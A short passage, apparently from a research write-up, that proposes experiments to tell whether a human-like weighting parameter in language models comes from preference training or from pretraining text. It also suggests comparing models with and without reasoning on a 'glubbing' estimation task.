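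The value of b in the base model matters most. If it is zero, and b in the copy trained on human comparisons matches the value predicted from the reward scores and β, training added the preference factor, and the resemblance to people follows from the formula's algebra. If b is already positive in the base model, the two influences multiply, and the control copy keeps the same b, the model learned a human-like weighting from text. If b rises with tuning even though the reward model gives all the numbers the same score, the product formula does not explain the increase.

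A positive b in both people and models could still have different causes. To investigate this, the researchers could change the task, for example by asking for an unhealthy amount of glubbing, and check whether a and b change in the same way in both groups. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) made a similar comparison by fitting one model with four parameters to people and language models as they tried to find which of four buttons was most likely to show red. Reasoning before answering brought the language models much closer to people in how they used the evidence, but only slightly closer in how they gathered it. The glubbing experiment should therefore test language models with and without reasoning, since people had only a few seconds to give their first number.
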